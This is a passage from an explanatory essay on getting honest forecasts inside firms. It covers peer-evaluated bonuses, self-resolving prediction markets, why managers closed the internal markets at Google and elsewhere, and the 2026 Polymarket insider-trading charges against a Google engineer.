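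Small rewards are a further weakness. The honest reviewer above earns $8 a design, which may not cover an hour of careful reading. The firm can pay more, but that raises the profit from judging by the slides just as much. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, by Shnayder and Parkes, applied several payment rules to three million grades that students on the online course platform edX had given each other, and examined how much the payments would vary and how strongly they would reward effort. Because the students had already given the grades, this simulation can't show how they would have behaved for money.

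### Colleagues who set each other's bonuses

Many firms skip these formulas and ask employees to rate each other. The ratings affect pay, which gives every rater an outside stake, as competition for promotion did in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

In a 2016 theoretical article, Joyee Deb, Jin Li and Arijit Mukherjee studied when such reports should count towards pay. If the evaluators are not the people whose effort the firm wants to reward, the firm can get both honest reports and full effort. In a team where everybody both works and evaluates, whatever the firm pays the engineer to report honestly on the tester also affects his incentive to do his own work. The best contract may then ignore a colleague's report, even when the report contains information about effort.

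A team bonus offers a partial solution. Grieder and Schuhmacher (2025), in *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations*, compared four ways of sharing one in a laboratory experiment with business students. Each group had a manager and three employees, who stayed together for eight rounds. The employees chose how much costly effort to contribute, and a fixed percentage of the group's output became the bonus pool. The employees could see each other's contributions, but the manager saw only the total. Each employee then proposed how to divide the pool. The four methods differed in whether employees proposed a split among all three of them or only between the other two, and in whether the manager decided the final split after seeing the proposals or a formula averaged them.

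If employees proposing how to split a bonus pool can include themselves, each has a reason to claim all of it. When all three do so, averaging their proposals gives each a third, however little they did. If they can't include themselves and the formula sets the bonuses, nobody's proposal can affect their own bonus.

Employees' proposals were less distorted when they couldn't include themselves, whether a manager or the formula made the final decision. Employees worked harder only when they couldn't include themselves and the formula decided, and this combination produced more effort than any of the other three. When managers decided, they gave low contributors more, and high contributors less, than the average of the proposals would have, as the kind managers do in Golman and Bhatia's model. Grieder and Schuhmacher found that how fair employees thought the split was explained the differences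 in effort.

The formula also narrows the gaps between bonuses, even if everyone is honest. Suppose the engineer did 50% of the work, the tester 30% and the lead 20%. The engineer divides the pool between the other two in the ratio 30 to 20, and the tester and lead each divide it between their two colleagues in the same way. After averaging, the engineer gets 45% of the pool, the tester 32% and the lead 23%. Two members can also collude. If the engineer and the tester each propose giving the other everything, they take the whole pool and the lead gets nothing. The experiment doesn't show how often real colleagues would do this, since its groups broke up after eight rounds.

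The director learns from such proposals who contributed most, but not how much the team achieved. The size of the pool has to depend on something he can measure, as it did in the experiment.

### Markets that settle themselves

A firm may want a probability for something it can never check, such as whether a feature the director cancelled would have sold. It could open a market and settle the securities at the final price, as Ford eventually did with its car features.

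That rewards traders for guessing what other traders will do, and the last trader can profit without guessing. Suppose the market uses the LMSR with *b* = 100 and the price of "would not have sold" stands at 0.50. The last trader can buy 138.6 securities for 91.6 units, which moves the price to 0.80. The securities then pay 0.80 each, or 110.9 in total, a certain gain of 19.3 whatever the truth about the feature. Pushing the price to 0.99 gains 63.7, and pushing it towards zero works equally well.

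Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market without this flaw. People forecast one at a time, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market ends with a small probability that the organizer has set. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. The final few people receive a flat fee, and everybody before them earns

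*b* · Σ *rᵢ* ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*),

where *p* is the forecast she found, *q* is the one she left, and *r* is the last forecast of all. This is the LMSR's payment, averaged over the outcomes with the last forecast as the weights. If the tester moves "would not have sold" from 50% to 80% and the last forecaster says 75%, she gains 12.3 units. Nobody knows who will come last, and whoever does can't profit from a false forecast.

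The organizer can't simply score each person's forecast against the next person's. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market starts at 50%, and the first forecaster has evidence that will put her at either 49% or 99%. The next person knows almost nothing. If the first forecaster believes 49% and says so, the next person roughly agrees, and the first forecaster scores −0.69. If she claims 99% instead, the next person believes her and says about 99%, and she scores −0.06. Forecasts that agree score better when they are confident, so she has a reason to mislead. Hiding her forecast from the next person doesn't solve the problem, because she would then shade it towards what everybody believed at the start.

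The remedy is to have enough people with their own evidence make forecasts after the person who lies. Their evidence then outweighs her false claim, and the last forecast becomes a reasonable substitute for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that it is then an equilibrium for everyone to be honest. There is still an uninformative equilibrium in which everybody repeats the same number, but everyone after the first person earns nothing in it, because people are paid only for improving on the previous forecast.

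The number of people this requires is a serious obstacle inside a firm. Suppose each person has one piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues' formula then requires 26 people between a forecaster and the end of the market to guarantee that, whatever she reports, her expected value for the last forecast is within five points of her own belief. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, the formula requires eight. These figures are upper limits, so fewer people may be enough, but a firm following the formula would need about 36 forecasters on average to score ten people at the 70% level.

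All of them also need separate evidence. If the tester and the engineers who forecast after her have heard the same rumour about the feature, the engineers' forecasts will confirm it, and the market will pay everyone who believed it. The theory also assumes that forecasters care only about their winnings, but the director who cancelled the feature would prefer the market to show that it wouldn't have sold, and so would anyone who wants to please him.

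Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests of the design. Garcin and Faltings (2014) provide the nearest evidence in *Swissnoise*. They ran ordinary prediction markets and peer prediction side by side on a public polling platform, and found that peer prediction could perform about as well while covering many more kinds of question. A firm could first try a self-resolving market on questions whose answers will later be known, such as launch dates. It could pay people according to the last forecast as soon as the market closed, then compare that forecast with what happened months later.

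## Why firms close or ignore accurate sources

Ford and Google both closed their internal markets, although the prices had been more accurate than the expert forecasts available to the companies. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies that acted sooner, where senior managers had a market shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became such a public debacle that Cowgill and Zitzewitz think most readers would have heard of it, though the two researchers couldn't name it.

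### Why managers close a market

A prediction market on a launch measures the project before it is finished. Without one, the first clear measure comes on the launch date or from customers' reactions afterwards, when there are many possible excuses. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that executives may prefer a noisy measure of their own performance, especially when they expect to disappoint.

A director who suspects that a prediction market would forecast a late launch would rather not have the market, because a slip that was forecast hurts the director's standing with the board more than one that was not. Suppose half of all directors are good at their jobs, and launches slip 40% of the time under a good one and 80% under a poor one. With no market, a slip lowers the board's estimate of the chance that its director is good from 50% to 33%. Now suppose a market predicts 80% of the slips under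 poor directors but only 30% of those under good ones, who tend to fix problems they can see coming. The board's estimate then falls to 16% after a slip that the market predicted, and rises to 64% after one that it missed.

A director with nothing to hide should want a prediction market on his project, because it would protect him if the project failed through bad luck. If boards expected every large project to have a market, they would suspect a director who refused one of hiding something, just as they can infer that test results are bad when a project lead doesn't offer them. But few firms run markets, so a board learns almost nothing from a refusal.

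Robin Hanson's explanation of why managers resist prediction markets fits this pattern. He argues that when a project fails, the manager's favourite excuse is that everything was going well until something happened that nobody could have foreseen. The manager can't use that excuse if the market has put the chance of failure at 80% for weeks. Hanson compares prediction markets to accounting. If no firm kept accounts, proposing to keep them would seem like accusing colleagues of theft, but if every firm kept them, proposing to stop would seem like planning to steal. On this view, the first few firms to adopt markets face the most resistance. The argument is plausible, but Hanson supports it with reasoning and anecdotes, and nobody has published what the managers in the four cases were thinking.

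Cowgill and Zitzewitz also offer a less damning explanation. Senior managers may already have known about the trouble, so the market only revealed it to everyone else. They might have had good reason to avoid that, because a firm can benefit from employees who think too well of their prospects. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite one study in which overconfident truck drivers chose more training, and another in which overconfident employees chose pay schemes that reward exceptional results much more than ordinary ones. Both tendencies lowered the employers' costs. The benefit doesn't extend to chief executives, since overconfident ones made mergers that did worse for shareholders. Koch ran its market partly in the hope of making its senior managers better calibrated.

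The two explanations can be told apart in principle. A director who only wanted to protect morale could have kept the market open to a few trusted people and read the prices himself, but one who wanted no record would have had to close it. Some of the four companies limited their markets and others shut them, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz don't say which companies did which.

Their last explanation concerns the law on inside information. A forecast that a key project will fail may be inside information, meaning unpublished information that would matter to investors. The firm must then stop the employees who know it from trading its shares, or tell shareholders early. Google had to consider this when choosing objectives for betting, and it ran no markets on the ones that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions.

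The threat of closure can distort a market that is still open. Suppose the tester believes the launch has an 80% chance of being late, and expects managers to close the market and cancel every trade if the price of "late" goes above 0.70. In an LMSR market with *b* = 100 that stands at 0.50, buying up to 0.80 would normally earn her 19.3 units on average, but she earns nothing if it triggers a closure. Stopping at 0.70 earns her 16.7, so she stops there. A colleague who is certain of a delay would do the same, so the director sees 70% whichever of them trades. The organizer could prevent this by promising to pay out on all trades after the launch date even if the market closes early.

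If managers close markets that forecast trouble correctly, the markets left for economists to study will make internal markets seem worse at forecasting trouble than they are. If only firms with successful markets share their data, that biases the research in the other direction, and there is no way to know which bias is larger.

### Prophit

Google has run two prediction markets for its employees, and neither closed because of an unwelcome price. Dan Schwarz, a former Google engineer who built the second, tells the history of both in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024). It is a participant's account, though he is frank about his own mistakes.

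The first was Prophit, the market that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. Bo Cowgill, then a Google employee, proposed it on a company message board after reading James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*, and several engineers offered to help. They built it in "20% time", the one day a week that Google let employees spend on their own projects. It opened in April 2005, and about a fifth of the company's employees placed bets over the next three years.

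The team saw the internal market as a trial version of a product for the public. Online gambling was mostly illegal in the United States, and the law differed from state to state, so Google tried to persuade a federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), to take charge of prediction markets and allow them. In 2008 the CFTC invited comments on how it should regulate them. Google hired lobbyists and joined Yahoo and Microsoft in backing a single proposal, which Cowgill and a colleague took to Washington in March 2010. By then many people blamed the financial crisis on lax supervision of new financial products. Congress tightened financial regulation that July with the Dodd-Frank Act, and interest in legalizing another new product died.

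The team couldn't get engineers because it had no public launch to work towards. It tried building the market into a social network for Chinese users, which Google later shut down. The last markets paid out in mid-2011. The next year, Cowgill wrote to the group that he regretted closing the internal market and that they should have treated it as a product in its own right.

Google closed Prophit because nobody whose budget could have paid for it depended on its prices. There was already evidence that it worked. One of its founders had analysed its accuracy, and Marginal Revolution covered a working version of the research in 2008, although the journal article didn't appear until 2015. As far as Schwarz reports, managers didn't object to its forecasts, and an executive had praised the traders in front of the whole company for betting against a hiring goal.

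### Gleangen

Schwarz joined Google in 2014 and later read Prophit's old code and e-mails. In 2018 he proposed building a successor designed for internal decisions from the start. Cowgill, Google's chief economist Hal Varian and Schwarz's friends all had doubts, so Schwarz moved to Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google.

Waymo had about 1,000 employees. Its divisions measured safety in different ways and could see different data, and engineers disagreed about which projects would make the cars safer. Schwarz built a prototype market on one set of safety metrics and showed the forecasts to every senior manager who would meet him. One vice-president agreed that the forecasts would help divisions understand each other's metrics, but said that his own division's goal was to restrict such information. Schwarz found no manager who would support the market. Prophit could include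 a question about how many people would use Gmail because every employee could look up the answer. Waymo was more guarded with information, particularly after its lawsuit accusing a former engineer of taking trade secrets to Uber.

He returned to Google and, in April 2020, opened a second market called Gleangen to all employees. Its early questions were about the pandemic, such as when offices would reopen. Several times, the market gave a high probability to a company policy long before Google adopted it.

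| | Prophit | Gleangen |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | April 2005 | April 2020 |
| Employees who bet | About 20% over three years | About 8%, or 15,000 people, by late 2022 |
| Main aim | A product for the public | Better decisions inside Google |
| Who ran it | Engineers, mostly in 20% time | Volunteers, then a small staff from 2022 |
| Latest known position | Last markets paid out in mid-2011 | Team still developing it in August 2024 |

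Getting people to bet was easier than getting managers to use the result. Schwarz ran pilots for one division after another, from smart-home devices to quantum computing. Most managers were friendly, but few would commit any resources.

The teams that forecast how many computers and how much power and land Google's data centres would need refused to use Gleangen, although most of their managers accepted that it would make the forecasts more accurate. A forecast that was too high could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and one that was too low could leave the company's main products short of computing power. But accuracy wasn't the managers' first priority. Hundreds of people made or used the forecasts, and the company judged the managers on whether the process was transparent, easy to adjust, accountable and compatible with other systems. The process also quietly settled which parts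 of Google got scarce resources. A forecast from a crowd of employees could have upset those allocations, and the managers stood to gain little from more accurate forecasts.

The supply-chain teams' problem was different from hiding bad news. In the cheap talk model, the lead and the director disagree about what number the director should believe, but he bases his decision on that number. In the supply-chain teams, the number was partly a record of a decision that people had already negotiated. A scoring rule wouldn't have changed that, because the managers weren't misreporting a belief.

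In 2022 Gleangen ran a contest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its questions were about Google's own plans, such as whether the company would build a model into Gmail by the following spring. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's top executives much more than it surprised employees close to Google's own models. Schwarz realized he had asked the wrong questions, because executives would have wanted to know what Microsoft and OpenAI were about to do.

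Schwarz draws the general lesson that forecasting a firm's own progress means dealing with managers who would rather not share data, or who want to be able to deny having seen a failure coming, while forecasts about competitors embarrass nobody at the firm. This is plausible, and the accuracy evidence points the same way, since Koch's markets on outside events showed almost no bias. But no executive ever got the chance to use such forecasts, so Schwarz's example shows only which questions Google didn't ask. Employees also know less about a competitor's plans than about their own firm's, and anyone can now read the prices on public markets about famous companies. An internal market therefore often adds least on the questions that managers resist least. Language models in 2022 were probably an exception, because Google's researchers understood what rivals could build better than most outsiders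 did.

Gleangen became part of Google's behavioural economics team shortly after the contest began, and Schwarz left the company that October. Keri Warr, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, announced at a conference in the summer of 2024 that the company had opened an internal market focused on decision-makers. It is unclear from public accounts whether either market is still running, or whether any decision at Google or Anthropic has depended on one.

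### Whether the forecasts were worth their cost

Another explanation for low adoption is that the forecasts aren't worth what they cost. Schwarz, citing Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, who wrote the Samotsvety review, says a market has to produce information worth more than the market costs to run.

Suppose the director will waste $100,000 if he books the advertising and the launch slips, and will lose $100,000 in sales if he doesn't book it and the product ships on time. Half of such launches are late, so without a forecast he expects to lose $50,000. A candid lead who gives well-calibrated forecasts, always of 30% or 70%, cuts the expected loss to $30,000. An equally well-calibrated market, with prices always at 20% or 80%, cuts it to $20,000. But if 40 people each spend two and a half hours on the market, at $100 an hour, their time costs as much as the $10,000 it saves over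 the lead's forecast. The market's advantage is much larger if the lead isn't candid, but the firm could then try cheaper remedies first, such as separating her forecast from her budget.

Internal prediction markets take more work to run than their prizes suggest. Schwarz wrote, bet on and settled more than a thousand Gleangen markets in 18 months, about 13 a week, while doing another job. Over 20 volunteers helped him, and none of their managers approved of them spending a day a week on it. He says he put too little effort into working out how a manager would use each forecast. Cowgill had advised him to sell the market like business software, with consulting for each client, which would have taken even more work.

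Cowgill and Zitzewitz originally hoped to choose at random which of Google's objectives got a market, to see whether having one changed how projects turned out. They calculated that Google had too few suitable objectives to detect any effect of a believable size, and most firms have fewer. So researchers have measured how much markets improve forecasts but not how much they improve decisions.

Cost explains some of the history well. A firm that runs markets on small questions for a few enthusiasts will lose interest when they leave, as most of Prophit's team had by 2010. But cost can't explain why managers close a working market because it forecast trouble, since they had already paid to set it up and a warning about an important project is the most valuable thing it could produce. It doesn't explain the supply-chain teams either, because with hundreds of millions of dollars at risk, even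 a slightly better forecast would have paid for the market many times over. The managers judged their own interests correctly, since they would have had to deal with the trouble while Google got the gain.

The four closures are few compared with the more than thirty other organizations on Cowgill and Zitzewitz's list of firms that ran markets, but firms have little reason to publicize such closures. Resistance probably matters most on a few large, embarrassing projects, while cost and indifference explain most other cases.

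Schwarz hoped that AI would reduce the time employees spend forecasting. In June 2024 members of the Gleangen team and Sarah Pratt, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared Gleangen's bettors with PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. The model did much better than chance but much worse than the crowd. Models have improved so much since then that the comparison is no guide to how one would do today. A program that matched the crowd would save most of the employees' time. To forecast a launch, however, it would need the fault list and the supplier's e-mails, and somebody would have to grant it the kind of access that the Waymo vice-president wanted to restrict. A program has no budget or reputation to protect, so it could report 20% where the lead reports 60%, but a manager who wants no record of the 20% will dislike it whether it comes from a program or a market.

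### When employees bet outside the firm

The law that stopped Prophit from going public has changed. In November 2020, a few months after Gleangen opened, the CFTC approved Kalshi, a public exchange for real-money bets on events. Polymarket, a rival that uses cryptocurrency, grew over the same period. An employee who knows a product is late may now find a public market on its launch date.

Suppose the internal price implies an 80% chance of a delay, while contracts on a public market that pay $1 if the project is late cost 30 cents. A tester who spent $1,000 on 3,333 contracts would receive $2,667 on average, an expected gain of $1,667. By comparison, Google's prizes for active traders were $25 to $100. The more accurate the internal market is and the more people can see its price, the more it is worth to someone who wants to misuse it.

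On 27 May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a Google software engineer over bets of this general kind, although his information came from a company database and not from an internal market. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the complaint alleges that he had access to an internal tool, marked "Google Confidential", that showed which people the public had searched for most. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025 he allegedly risked about $2.75 million on related Polymarket markets under the name AlphaRaccoon, and made about $1.2 million when Google published its yearly list. He is charged with violating the Commodity Exchange Act, which carries up to ten years in prison, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry up to 20 years each. The CFTC filed a parallel civil case.

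The complaint describes bets that looked odd to anyone without the data. According to Fortune (2026), the engineer allegedly bet that the musician d4vd would come first when the site's odds implied almost no chance of it. He also allegedly staked $937,688 that Bianca Censori, the wife of the rapper Kanye West, would not come first, at an implied probability of about 85%. The 85% must refer to her not coming first, because at the opposite odds the bet would have earned over $5 million, more than four times what he allegedly earned in total. At 85% it would have earned about $165,000.

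The case also matters to firms that run no market of their own. *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, calls this the first charge of insider trading on a prediction market against an employee of a public company. According to the complaint, Google kept the list secret because early disclosure could reduce the public's interest in it and the advertising revenue it brings. Investors would hardly have cared who came first. *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, points out that such data wouldn't normally count as inside information about the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It became valuable because Polymarket had listed bets on it. A firm therefore can't settle in advance which of its secrets someone could trade on, because the answer can change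 whenever a public market lists a new question.

Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, prohibits trading on private information only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty of trust to its source. Betting in an internal market therefore seems safe, since the firm is the source and has invited its employees to bet. Using the same knowledge to bet on Polymarket without permission could breach that duty. The rule is narrower than securities law in other respects, but Levin and colleagues note that some public markets' own rules are stricter. They also warn that someone who can influence an event, as an engineer can influence a launch, may break the rules by trading on it.

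On 2 September, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, according to a Wired report reprinted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argue that his wagers were ordinary bets and not financial instruments under the Commodity Exchange Act, that the United States has no authority over a man living in Zurich who bet on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. They don't flatly deny that he made money from Google's information. Todd Phillips, an expert on financial regulation, expects the question of whether the wagers were financial instruments to reach the Supreme Court. If the defence wins on that question, much of the legal risk to employees would disappear, but their employers could still dismiss them.

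An employer's confidentiality policies now carry legal weight because they help establish the duty that an employee is accused of breaching. The complaint states that the engineer had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality and ethics policies. Google put him on leave. Akin Gump advises companies, including private ones, to check whether their personal trading rules cover bets on events, train staff in those rules, and monitor public event contracts that concern the company.

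Independent evaluators face the same temptation. In September, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) reported a case at one of the large accounting firms. An auditor with no stake in a client's success gets one by betting on it, even if the firm has removed every link between reviewers and project leads. A ban on such bets is easy to write but hard to enforce when people can trade under an alias, as the Google engineer allegedly did.

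The simplest way for a firm to limit leaks from its own prediction market is to show the prices only to people already cleared to know the launch date. But this excludes others who may have useful information, such as a tester in another building or an engineer who has heard from the supplier.
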